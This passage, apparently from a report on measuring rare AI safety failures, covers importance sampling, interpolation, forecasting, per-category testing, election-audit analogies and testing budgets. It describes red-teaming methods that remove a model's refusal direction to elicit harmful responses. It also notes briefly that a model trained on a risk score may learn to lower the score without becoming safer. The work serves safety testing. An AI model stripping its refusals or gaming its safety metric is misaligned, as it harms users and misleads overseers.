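Here h(x) is 1 if response x is a failure and 0 otherwise, P(x) is its probability under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the unsafe version. The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every failure the original can.

For example, suppose the original model gives harmful answer A in 5 of every 100,000 runs and harmful answer B in another 5, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version gives each answer in 25% of runs. Every failure has a weight of 0.00005/0.25, or 0.0002. In 500 runs the tester should see about 250 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 4.5% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

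Real unsafe versions match the original less well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

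They built the unsafe versions by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They compared the average activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly removed it. They could also blend the unsafe and original models' word probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few words. Both options keep the unsafe version close to the original. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

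This method matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful responses in plain sampling, and a request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing none in 10,000 runs. A single failure in 10,000 runs is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

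*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested much rarer events. The researchers chose events whose true probability they could calculate separately, mostly the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word) in the output. For each event, they trained a modified copy of the model to produce it more often. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even when training is included.

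However, the largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were not safety failures. The training also needs a signal that improves as the model gets closer to the event. A token's probability is a natural signal when the event is producing that token, but a signal is harder to find when the event is an agent deleting another team's file.

Rewording a request can also change the estimated rate of harmful responses by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully about once in a million runs to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 paraphrases of that request, the highest estimate was 19%.

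### When a few responses dominate the estimate

Importance sampling works badly when the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. Yang and colleagues separate this problem from the simpler one of seeing too few failures:

(standard error / true rate)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the unsafe version's failure rate, and D measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original's. In the example above, r is 0.5 and D is 0.

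Suppose the unsafe version gives answer A in 50% of runs but answer B in only 1 in 10,000. The weights become 0.0001 for A and 0.5 for B, and D rises to about 1,250. In 500 runs, there is a 95% chance that B never appears, which leaves an estimate of about 5 in 100,000, half the true rate. If B appears once, it adds 0.5/500 to the estimate, making it about ten times the true rate.

When B is missing, the tester cannot tell from the results. Every observed failure has the same weight, so the effective sample size looks ideal, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 4.6 to 5.4 in 100,000, even though the true rate is 10 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues point out that testers cannot use the observed weights to confirm that the unsafe version covers failures nobody has seen.

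Long responses make extreme weights more likely, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the original model, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

Some methods find no failures and give an estimated rate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, saw this with input searches on very small models, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They also found that the best method depended on how errors were scored. A method that tended to overestimate did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A tester who worries most about false reassurance might therefore prefer it to a less biased method.

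### Interpolating between a safe and an unsafe model

Instead of relying on one unsafe version, a tester can measure several models between it and the original. A language model chooses each token by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. The tester mixes the scores from the two models:

mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × unsafe logits

This is the unsafe version at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are fairly common, plots its logarithm against α, and extends a straight line through the points to α = 1. If the failure rates were 10%, 1% and 0.1% at α = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the line would give 1 in 100,000 for the original model. This estimate is sensitive to the last point, and would roughly double if the rate measured there were 0.15% instead of 0.1%.

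There is some reason to expect a straight line. If a failure depends on a single choice between two tokens, its log odds change exactly in proportion to α, and for rare failures the odds are almost the same as the rate. For longer responses, the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models or failures.

A 2026 experiment tested interpolation on the small model Qwen 3 4B, using a copy with the refusal direction removed as the unsafe version. Among harmful requests that had got no compliant responses in 100 runs, the task was to predict which would get at least one in 100,000. Interpolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it outperformed importance sampling. The experiment measured how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their failure rates.

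Interpolation can also miss a kind of failure. In the second A-and-B example, B stays rare at every value of α, so the tester would fit the line to A alone and again get an estimate of about half the true rate.

A related technique exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* describes a model that gave harmful responses about once in 10,000 runs after training on data that included 5% bad medical advice. Across several training mixtures of this kind, amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common. This helps testers find failures but does not by itself measure how often the unamplified model fails.

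### Testing more of the prompts that cause failures

"Five-nines" reliability means a 99.999% success rate, or one failure in 100,000. To study very reliable models, Kim and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems as templates with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They changed how they sampled prompts instead of changing the model.

The failures clustered around particular values. On one template, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The method starts with random values, gradually draws more of those that appear in failures, and then reweights the results as in importance sampling. The weights depend only on how the tester chose the prompts, so the tester only needs to be able to send prompts and read responses.

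The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but many others were between one- and fivefold. Failures outside the oversampled value limit the saving. If one value accounts for 82% of failures and the other 18% are spread evenly over the remaining prompts, oversampling that value cannot save more than a factor of 1/0.18, or about 5.6. The measured savings on the gpt-oss template were between 2.4- and 5.4-fold.

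The 156-fold saving also came from a test that took a majority vote over 16 answers to each problem, and voting over four answers gave almost no saving. Voting removes occasional mistakes and leaves the consistent ones, which are easier to target. But a safety tester usually has to count the occasional failures too. Despite the paper's title, most of the measured failure rates were well above 1 in 100,000.

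Another approach estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If a tenth of prompts cause fairly bad behaviour, a tenth of those cause worse behaviour, and so on, the behaviour at the fifth stage has a probability of 1 in 100,000. At each stage, the tester generates new prompts similar to the ones that have caused the worst behaviour so far. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method, with as few as 200 evaluations, to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave extremely long responses.

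The method needs a graded measure of severity, such as response length, because a pass-or-fail score would not show which prompts were getting closer to a failure. The prompts came from a random procedure that picks tokens using another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) searches among responses instead of prompts. Yang and colleagues tried that kind of search for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 and found none.

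### Forecasting failures from the riskiest prompts

A developer who has tested only a thousand prompts may want to know how bad the worst of millions will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both get refusals in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the other 1 in 10,000. A count of failures would not show this difference.

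They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is equivalent to a power law:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−s), where s = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The probability's exponent of ten shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in n, the forecast is that 1 prompt in 10,000 exceeds 0.2% and 1 in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%.

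Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts could forecast the worst result in a much larger set. The prompts requested instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful output) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

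The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

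Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways to give the same information. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* suggests using a few thousand prompts to estimate the worst case among millions, far more than the 90,000 in the worst-case tests.

The power law can fail even when the developer draws the test prompts at random from real use. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 5,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including none, while 90,000 prompts would include about 18. If the test includes none, the line describes only the safer kinds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) also shows that the forecast is too low when the highest scores rise faster than a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as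 toxic and measured the chance that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

They propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error for a small model by a factor of 3.2 with little change to its ordinary responses. But a model trained on a particular risk score may learn to lower that score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

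Angell and colleagues suggest getting the elicitation probabilities from importance sampling, which would avoid relying on one harmful sentence. They forecast the worst results on unseen prompts accurately, but their test was fairly easy because they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request had versions in both the test set and the set they were forecasting.

### Access to the model and the cost of updates

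| Method | What the tester needs | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with steering, Angell and colleagues | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer runs | The unsafe version may miss a kind of failure |
| Importance sampling with training, Yang and colleagues | Model weights and a training signal for each failure | Over 800 times as efficient for the rarest events | As above, and no test on real safety failures |
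| Interpolation | Token scores from both versions | Up to 30 times fewer runs to rank requests | The line may bend or miss a kind of failure |
| Oversampling risky prompts, Kim and colleagues | Ordinary access and prompt templates | Often 1 to 5 times fewer runs, at most 156 | Little saving if failures are spread out |
| Sampling in stages, Eshra and colleagues | Ordinary access and a graded severity score | Estimates from as few as 200 runs | Artificial prompts |
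| Forecasting, Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many runs of each prompt | 86% within a factor of ten, from 900 prompts to 90,000 | Rare kinds of prompts may be missing |

An outside tester who can only send prompts and read responses cannot use the first three methods. They could make forecasts by running each prompt many times, but 100 runs would rarely distinguish an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

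Developers have the necessary access, but they may have to rebuild the unsafe version after updating the model. Steering does this with fairly little compute because it needs no training. Testing 313 requests with 10,000 plain runs each would take 3.13 million runs, compared with 313,000 for importance sampling with 1,000 runs each. Even if choosing the settings took 10,000 runs on each of 31 requests, the importance sampling total would about double, to a fifth of the plain runs. Yang and colleagues' 800-fold figure already includes training, but they train a separate copy for each event, so a developer with a list of 100 failures would have to train 100 copies after every update.

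A developer could keep using the old unsafe version after updating the model. The estimate would still be right on average, because the weights can use the updated model's probabilities. The developer could even reuse the old responses and their safety judgements and calculate only new weights.

The estimate can miss a failure that the update adds if the old unsafe version rarely produces it. Suppose that, in the second A-and-B example, an update makes answer B 100 times as common, raising the true failure rate from 10 to 505 in 100,000. The old unsafe version would still have a 95% chance of missing B in 500 runs, in which case the estimate would stay at about 5 in 100,000. A thousand ordinary runs of the updated model would have a 99% chance of showing at least one failure.

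## How finely can one round's results be broken down?

Testers can detect a large rise in a model's overall failure rate with a thousand ordinary runs. They usually also report results by type of harm, language, user group or the tools the model can use, because a low average can hide one bad category. If a model fails 0.5% of the time in 19 of 20 equally common categories and 8% of the time in the other, its overall failure rate is about 0.9%, which would meet a 1% limit.

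### Each category needs its own minimum

A verdict on one category depends only on the items in that category, so the round-size formula applies to each category separately. With a 1% failure limit, a round needs 1,061 items to catch a 2% failure rate with a 1% chance of false reassurance. If the tester spreads those items over 20 categories, each gets about 53, and a single failure puts a category over the limit. A category with a true failure rate of 2% would pass 34% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would fail 23% of the time.

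If the tester instead gives each of the 20 categories 1,061 items, each verdict has a 1% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one verdict is misleading is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. Correlated errors can lower this figure. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers six comparisons among four models, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive would be 26% if the comparisons were independent, but it was about 19% in a simulation.

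To keep the total at 1%, the tester can allow each category a 0.05% chance of misleading. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The stricter limit raises z from 2.33 to 3.29, which doubles z² and therefore the number of items per category. Twenty categories with twice as many items each make the round 40 times as large:

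| Categories reported | Misleading limit for each | Items for each | Items in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overall rate only) | 1% | 1,061 | 1,061 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1,624 | 8,100 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 2,122 | 42,400 |
| 240 | 0.004% | 3,034 | 728,000 |

The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which is less accurate for such small chances. With 2,122 items, an exact calculation gives a category with a 2% failure rate only about a 0.02% chance of false reassurance, but it gives a category with a 0.5% rate about a 0.14% chance of a false alarm. A tester who also wants to keep the total chance of a false alarm to 1% would need somewhat more items.

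The last row covers every combination of eight types of harm, five languages, three user groups and two tool settings. Reporting each breakdown separately requires only 18 figures, and every item counts towards four of them, so about 16,700 evenly mixed items would be enough. But separate breakdowns would not reliably reveal a failure confined to one combination, such as self-harm prompts in one language.

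Published breakdowns can be far too fine for their samples. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audits a content-moderation system for differences between languages. The system's rate of wrongly flagging acceptable items was 8 percentage points higher for items with no identifiable language than for English ones. But the first group had only 12 acceptable items, and the 95% interval for its rate ran from 5% to 45%. The published figures fit two wrong flags out of 12, compared with four out of 46 for English, so one fewer wrong flag in the small group would have put its rate slightly below the English one. The audit found no significant difference, and it could not add items because its test set was fixed.

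Even a statistically significant result in a small group may be unreliable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of medical AI, found that standard large-sample tests were poorly calibrated for very small subgroups.

### How one sample can serve many election contests

US ballots often include dozens of contests, and officials can use the same sample to audit several of them. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) explains why this need not require a stricter standard for each contest. Officials avoid a full hand count only if the sample confirms every contest. If one reported outcome is wrong, the chance that the sample confirms it is at most the risk limit, and having to confirm the other contests too cannot make officials more likely to wrongly avoid the hand count. *RiLACS* (2021) uses the same reasoning for contests with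 several candidates, where the sample must confirm that every winner beat every loser.

A safety tester can require a model to pass every category before approving it. If there are 20 categories of 1,000 items each and the limit is ten failures per category, a model with a 2% failure rate in even one category has at most about a 1% chance of approval. This rule also causes more false alarms, since a model with a 0.5% failure rate in every category has a 24% chance of failing at least one category.

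This rule protects a single verdict on the whole model. If the tester publishes 20 separate verdicts, several could be wrong. In *Auditing a collection of races simultaneously*, Stark (2009) controls the *familywise error rate*, which in an election is the chance that at least one wrong outcome goes uncorrected.

When every contest appears on every ballot, the contest with the tightest margin determines the sample size. Local contests are harder to sample because most ballots don't include them. As a rule of thumb, if a contest appears on a fraction f of the cards (the separate sheets of a ballot), a random sample of all cards must be about 1/f times as large as a sample of only the cards that include the contest.

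Officials can avoid this with *card-style data*, a list of which contests appear on which card. *More style, less work* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2020) gives an example with 10,000 single-card ballots and two contests, each with a 10% margin. One contest is on every card and the other is on a tenth of them. The audit compares each sampled card with the machine's record of it. Officials need to sample 64 cards for the large contest. Without card-style data, they need 721 for the small one. With it, they can expect about six of the first 64 cards to include the small contest, so they draw 58 more that do, for a total of 122 cards across both contests.

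Officials give every card a random number so that the same card can count towards several contests without biasing the sample. For each contest, they take the relevant cards with the lowest numbers until they have enough.

Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2023), in *Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice*, estimated the savings for real elections in Orange County, California, with a 5% risk limit and no machine errors:

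| Election | Contests | Cards without card-style data | Cards with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 181 | 3,094,308 (all) | 20,112 |
| 2022 | 214 | 1,989,415 (all but one) | 62,251 |

Three very close contests accounted for most of the 2022 sample. Without them, it would have been 22,110 cards. A school board race with a margin of 0.03% needed a sample of 21,772 of its 23,512 cards. The US Senate race, which appeared on 994,227 cards and had a margin of about 1%, needed a sample of 626.

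Testers can save items in the same way by labelling prompts before running them. If a language makes up 2% of use, a random draw would need about 106,000 prompts to include 2,122 in that language, but with labels the tester can draw those 2,122 directly. The category whose failure rate is closest to the limit will still need the most items.

### The cost of a separate guarantee for each category

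In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) measured how much more data anytime-valid tests need to give a separate guarantee for each category. Hait used existing results from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, to count the paired comparisons needed to show that Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. A single test of the average across subjects needed a median of 305 comparisons. A method that kept a valid interval for every subject needed between 23,985 and 30,385 with the best sampling plan, depending on how the subjects were weighted.

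In a simplified case, Hait shows that the number of items needed grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. The 57-interval method is deliberately conservative, and Hait notes that sharper stratified methods exist for testers who need only the overall result.

Some options between these extremes need fewer comparisons. Hait chose three ways of weighting the subjects in advance. It took a median of 185 to 205 comparisons to show that Llama was ahead under one of them, and 285 to show that it was ahead under all three. Testing all three together needed no correction, for the same reason as in an election audit. Reporting a separate interval for each took 445.

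The pooled test cannot replace results for individual subjects. Llama's lead averaged about 10 points but ranged from 0.3 to 31.6 points across subjects. A safety tester who pools categories could miss equally large variation in failure rates.

### Sampling more from risky categories

Testers can divide the items into groups, or *strata*, and sample some more heavily than others. For the most precise overall failure rate, the standard rule is Neyman allocation:

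nⱼ = N × wⱼsⱼ / Σ wₖsₖ

Here N is the total number of items, wⱼ is the category's share of use, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of a single score, √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)). If some categories cost more to test, the tester divides each category's number of items by the square root of its cost per item, then rescales the numbers to fit the budget.

Suppose 95% of conversations have a failure rate of 0.1% and the other 5% have a rate of 5%. With 10,000 items, the formula allocates about 2,660 to the riskier category, instead of the 500 it would get in proportion to use. The standard error of the overall rate drops from 0.058 to 0.041 percentage points, about the same drop as from doubling the number of items. The tester must then weight the results by each category's share of use. Without weighting, the expected estimate of the overall rate would be 1.4% instead of the true 0.35%.

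This method's weakness is that the tester has to guess the failure rates in advance. If a category seems safe and gets only 50 items, a model that fails 2% of the time in that category has a 36% chance of showing no failures. The tester can give more weight to categories where a failure would be especially serious, but the weighted average is then no longer the failure rate among users.

Reweighting also requires knowing how likely each item was to enter the sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated a sample in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as others. Estimates that ignored this difference were biased, and a larger sample did not remove the bias. A safety tester who mostly reviews conversations that users complained about would have the same problem.

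### Pulling small categories towards the average

A *hierarchical model* uses results from other categories to steady the estimate for a small one. In its simplest form,

adjusted rate = g × category's observed rate + (1 − g) × average rate, where g = V / (V + D)

V is the variance of the true rates across categories, and D is the sampling variance of this category's observed rate. A category with few items has a large D, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average.

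This adjustment reduces random error but can hide a dangerous category. Suppose the average failure rate is 1%, categories' true rates typically differ from it by half a percentage point, and one category has six failures in 100 items. If the tester calculates D from the average rate, g is 0.20 and the category's adjusted rate is only 2.0%. Yet a category with a true rate of 1% would produce six or more failures only about once in 1,900 rounds. If the category had 2,000 items and the same observed rate of 6%, its adjusted rate would be 5.2%.

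Kawano and colleagues used more elaborate versions to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, with about 27 labelled answers for each. Without pooling, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points. Pulling every estimate towards a common average barely helped. The error dropped to 5.9 points when the statistical model also used earlier AI models' results on the same questions and grouped related tasks. Small categories gain the most from this approach, but their estimates also depend most on its assumptions being right.

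Testers can guard against hidden failures by comparing results with and without pooling. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory tasks, fitted both kinds of model to five tasks. It chose the pooled model by comparing how well the two models predicted data left out of the fitting. A model that predicts well on average can still give a poor estimate for an unusual category, so a safety report should also include the raw counts.

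### Screening first, then testing the flagged categories

A tester can also run a small test of every category and save most of the items for the suspicious ones. For example:

1. Run 500 items in each of 20 categories.
2. Flag every category with at least two failures.
3. Run 2,122 new items in each flagged category and base the verdict on those alone.

The screening stage uses 10,000 items and has a 0.05% chance of missing a category with a 2% failure rate. If two categories have that rate and the other 18 have a rate of 0.1%, screening flags between three and four categories on average. The whole test then takes about 17,700 items on average, compared with 42,400 without screening. But if every category has a rate of 0.5%, screening flags about 14 of them and the total is about 40,300, a saving of only about 2,100 items.

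No second stage, however large, can correct a miss in the first. With only 100 items per category in the first stage, a category with a 2% failure rate would be missed 40% of the time.

The second stage uses new items because some categories are flagged by chance. A category with a true rate of 0.1% is flagged only if its observed rate is at least 0.4%, so including the first 500 items would overstate its rate. Hait similarly recommends a separate confirmatory stage after an extensive search. Election officials, by contrast, can keep earlier ballots in their sample because their stopping rule already accounts for repeated checks. In the Orange County procedure, they stop auditing each contest once the sample confirms its result and draw more cards for the rest.

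### How strict should the correction be?

Researchers disagree about how strictly to correct for multiple comparisons. The software library *evalci* corrects across every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. It offers Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold and then relaxes the threshold for each larger one. It also offers the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results.

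Vaccaro and colleagues argue that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and they consider missed dangers worse than false alarms. They recommend lenient corrections and want researchers to publish both corrected and raw p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals.

A calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 items in each of 20 categories and raises an alarm only when a failure rate is significantly above 1%. Without a correction, at the 5% level, an alarm takes 16 failures. With a Bonferroni correction, it takes 21:

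| | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a category with a 2% failure rate | 85% | 44% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm if all 20 rates are exactly 1% | 63% | 3% |

The correction hides danger here because the tester must prove that a category is unsafe. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss also work this way, since they look for evidence that AI increases people's ability to cause harm. If a developer must instead prove that each category is safe, a strict correction makes approval harder. To show with 95% confidence that all 20 failure rates are below 1%, the developer would need 597 items without a failure in each category under a Bonferroni correction, compared with 299 if each category were tested without the correction.

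## How often can a model be tested on a fixed budget?

A round that checks 20 categories against a 1% failure limit takes about 42,400 items, so weekly rounds would take about 2.2 million items a year. Most testers would have to run fewer rounds, report fewer categories or accept more misleading results. Election officials have a smaller version of this problem, because every round of an audit takes staff time before anyone reads a ballot.

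### What an audit round costs

Broadrick and colleagues estimate the total work of an audit as

work = (ballots × work per ballot) + (rounds × work per round) + one-off work

The one-off work includes drawing up the ballot manifest. Broadrick and colleagues measure work in units of finding and reading one ballot, and in their main example each round adds overhead equal to 1,000 ballots. At 75 seconds a ballot, that is about 21 hours of staff time for planning the round and communicating with the counties. They consider this a low estimate for Virginia's 133 counties and describe it as about 15 minutes per county, although 21 hours divided by 133 is about 9 minutes.

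Smaller rounds reduce the number of ballots but increase the number of rounds. If every round has the same probability p of ending the audit, an audit takes 1/p rounds on average, or 3.3 rounds at p = 0.3 and 1.4 at p = 0.7. In simulations of the Virginia presidential contest, the total work was lowest when p was about 0.7. Below that, the extra rounds added more work than the smaller samples saved, and above it the rounds were larger than they usually needed to be.

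Officials who set a misleading limit of 0.01 need a stopping probability of about 0.8 instead, but this adds little work. The first round grows from about 1,420 relevant ballots to about 1,800, by the bell-curve approximation. But the average number of rounds drops from 1.43 to 1.25, which saves overhead equivalent to about 180 ballots. The net increase in work is probably equivalent to less than 200 ballots, out of a total of more than 2,800.

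This result depends on the overhead of setting up each round. If there were almost none, the audit requiring the least work would use very small rounds, and officials would have to draw many more ballots to meet the limit on misleading results. With very high overhead, the audit requiring the least work would already use large rounds and might meet that limit with no extra work.

Broadrick and colleagues also count the work of opening each box of ballots, since a ballot from a new box takes about twice as long as one from an open box. They model elapsed time separately. Counties work in parallel, so a round lasts until the slowest county finishes, which in Virginia is probably Fairfax, with 551,000 votes. Safety testers can likewise run thousands of items in parallel, so checking the results may take longer than running the items.

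### The budget rule

A safety test has the same two kinds of cost. Each item costs c, for running the model and judging its answer. Each round also has a fixed cost f, for setting up the test, checking the judge against human labels, reviewing unclear cases and writing up the results. If the minimum round has n items and the yearly budget is B, then

rounds per year ≤ B / (nc + f)

Suppose a tester has $100,000 a year, each item costs $1 and each round has a fixed cost of $1,000. A round of 1,061 items, enough to catch a 2% failure rate under a 1% limit with a 1% chance of false reassurance, would cost $2,061. The tester could afford 48 of them, or nearly one a week. The table applies the same prices to other round sizes worked out earlier. The last column is the average time between a change to the model and the next round, if rounds are evenly spaced and the change comes at a random moment:

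| What each round must detect | Items | Cost of a round | Rounds a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% overall rate, with a 1% limit | 1,061 | $2,061 | 48 | 4 days |
| The same, with five runs per prompt and ρ = 0.48 | 3,100 | $4,100 | 24 | 8 days |
| A 1.5% overall rate, with a 1% limit | 3,200 | $4,200 | 23 | 8 days |
| A 2% rate in any of 5 categories | 8,100 | $9,100 | 10 | 18 days |
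| A 0.2% overall rate, with a 0.1% limit | 10,800 | $11,800 | 8 | 23 days |
| A 2% rate in any of 20 categories | 42,400 | $43,400 | 2 | 91 days |
| A 1.1% overall rate, with a 1% limit | 59,000 | $60,000 | 1 | 183 days |

Testers can therefore have weekly results or detailed results on this budget, but not both. The prices are invented, and real ones vary widely. A short question scored by a cheap judge may cost less than a cent, while an agent that works on a task for an hour may cost many dollars. For the 1,061-item round, the number of rounds a year would be:

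| | $0.10 per item | $1 per item | $10 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $1,000 | 90 | 48 | 8 |
| Fixed cost of $10,000 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

With a fixed cost of $10,000 and items at 10 cents, a tester could use ten times as many items in every round and still afford nine rounds, so small rounds make no sense. With a fixed cost of $1,000 and items at $10, the items account for over 90% of the cost, and eliminating the fixed cost would allow only one more round. That tester would save more by using fewer items, for example with a sequential test that stops early when the model is far from the limit.

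A developer may not be free to choose the number of rounds. If every update requires a test, the release schedule sets the number of rounds, R, and the budget limits their size:

items per round ≤ (B/R − f) / c

At the prices above, 52 updates a year would leave 923 items for each test, somewhat below the minimum. With 100 updates, the fixed costs alone would use up the whole budget.

Testers can also run items more often than they judge the results. A tester who runs 50 items a day uses 18,250 a year, enough for 17 rounds of 1,061. Running them daily loses no information if the tester waits about three weeks before judging the total, and the daily results can reveal a very large change in the meantime. This works well when the fixed cost of a daily run is close to zero, but the pooled result has a clear meaning only if the model stayed the same throughout.

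### How errors accumulate over a year

A 1% chance of a misleading result sounds small for one round, but the risk grows with every round. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misleading round in a year of weekly tests is

1 − 0.99^52 = 0.41

To keep the chance of a misleading result over the whole year to 5%, the tester must reduce it to about 0.1% per round. This raises z from 2.33 to 3.09. Round size is proportional to z², so each round must be about 1.8 times as large, increasing the 1,061-item round to about 1,880 items.

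On a fixed budget, larger rounds also mean fewer rounds, and so fewer chances to be misled. At the prices above, $100,000 would pay for 36 rounds of 1,745 items over the year, with a 5% chance that at least one round is misleading. The same budget would pay for 48 rounds of 1,061 items, but that chance would rise to 38%.

The formula underestimates false alarms at such low failure rates. If the true rate stays at 0.5%, an exact calculation shows that a 1,880-item round has about a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, and that the chance of at least one in 52 rounds is roughly 17%. Keeping the yearly chance to 5% would require about 2,300 items per round.

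The two kinds of error also do different amounts of damage in repeated testing. An unsafe model that passes one weekly round by luck will probably fail the next, so the false reassurance lasts about a week. The chance that it passes two independent rounds in a row is 1 in 10,000. A false alarm, however, may lead the developer to withdraw a good model or spend days looking for a nonexistent fault, and a later pass does not undo that damage.

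A tester can reduce false alarms cheaply by running a second round with new items after every failed round and rejecting the model only if it fails both. If an acceptable model has a 1% chance of failing each round, its chance of failing both is 0.01%, or about 0.5% over a year of weekly tests. It would need an extra round only about once every two years. But an unsafe model gets two chances to pass, so the risk of false reassurance rises from 1% to about 2%, and rejecting the model takes longer. The tester also needs to keep some money in reserve because the extra rounds come at unpredictable times.

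These figures assume new prompts in every round. If the tester uses the same prompts each week, the results tend to agree, and the chance of at least one misleading round is lower than 41%. But an unlucky choice of prompts can then produce the same wrong result all year.

### A coding test with 50 tasks a day

Every day, MarginLab, a company independent of the AI developers, tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. It publishes the share that the agent completes. The tracker measures capability, not safety, but the statistics are the same. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 quotes MarginLab's statement that it always tests the latest release of Claude Code with the best current model. The result therefore depends on the software around the model as well as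 on the model.

With a pass rate of 58% and 50 independent tasks, the standard error is 7.0 percentage points and the 95% range is about ±14 points. A drop from 58% to 45% in a single day's score would therefore not be good evidence of a change, so MarginLab also reports weekly and monthly results. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a news article about a later version of the tracker, lists the changes MarginLab counts as significant: 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The simple formula gives the same figure for 50 runs but slightly larger ones for 350 and 1,400 runs (5.2 and 2.6 points).

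In late January 2026, the tracker reported a significant drop from 58% to 54%, based on 655 runs in 30 days. This started a long argument on the forum Hacker News, which the website frontpage reproduces. Many users already suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening its models to save money, and some saw the drop as proof.

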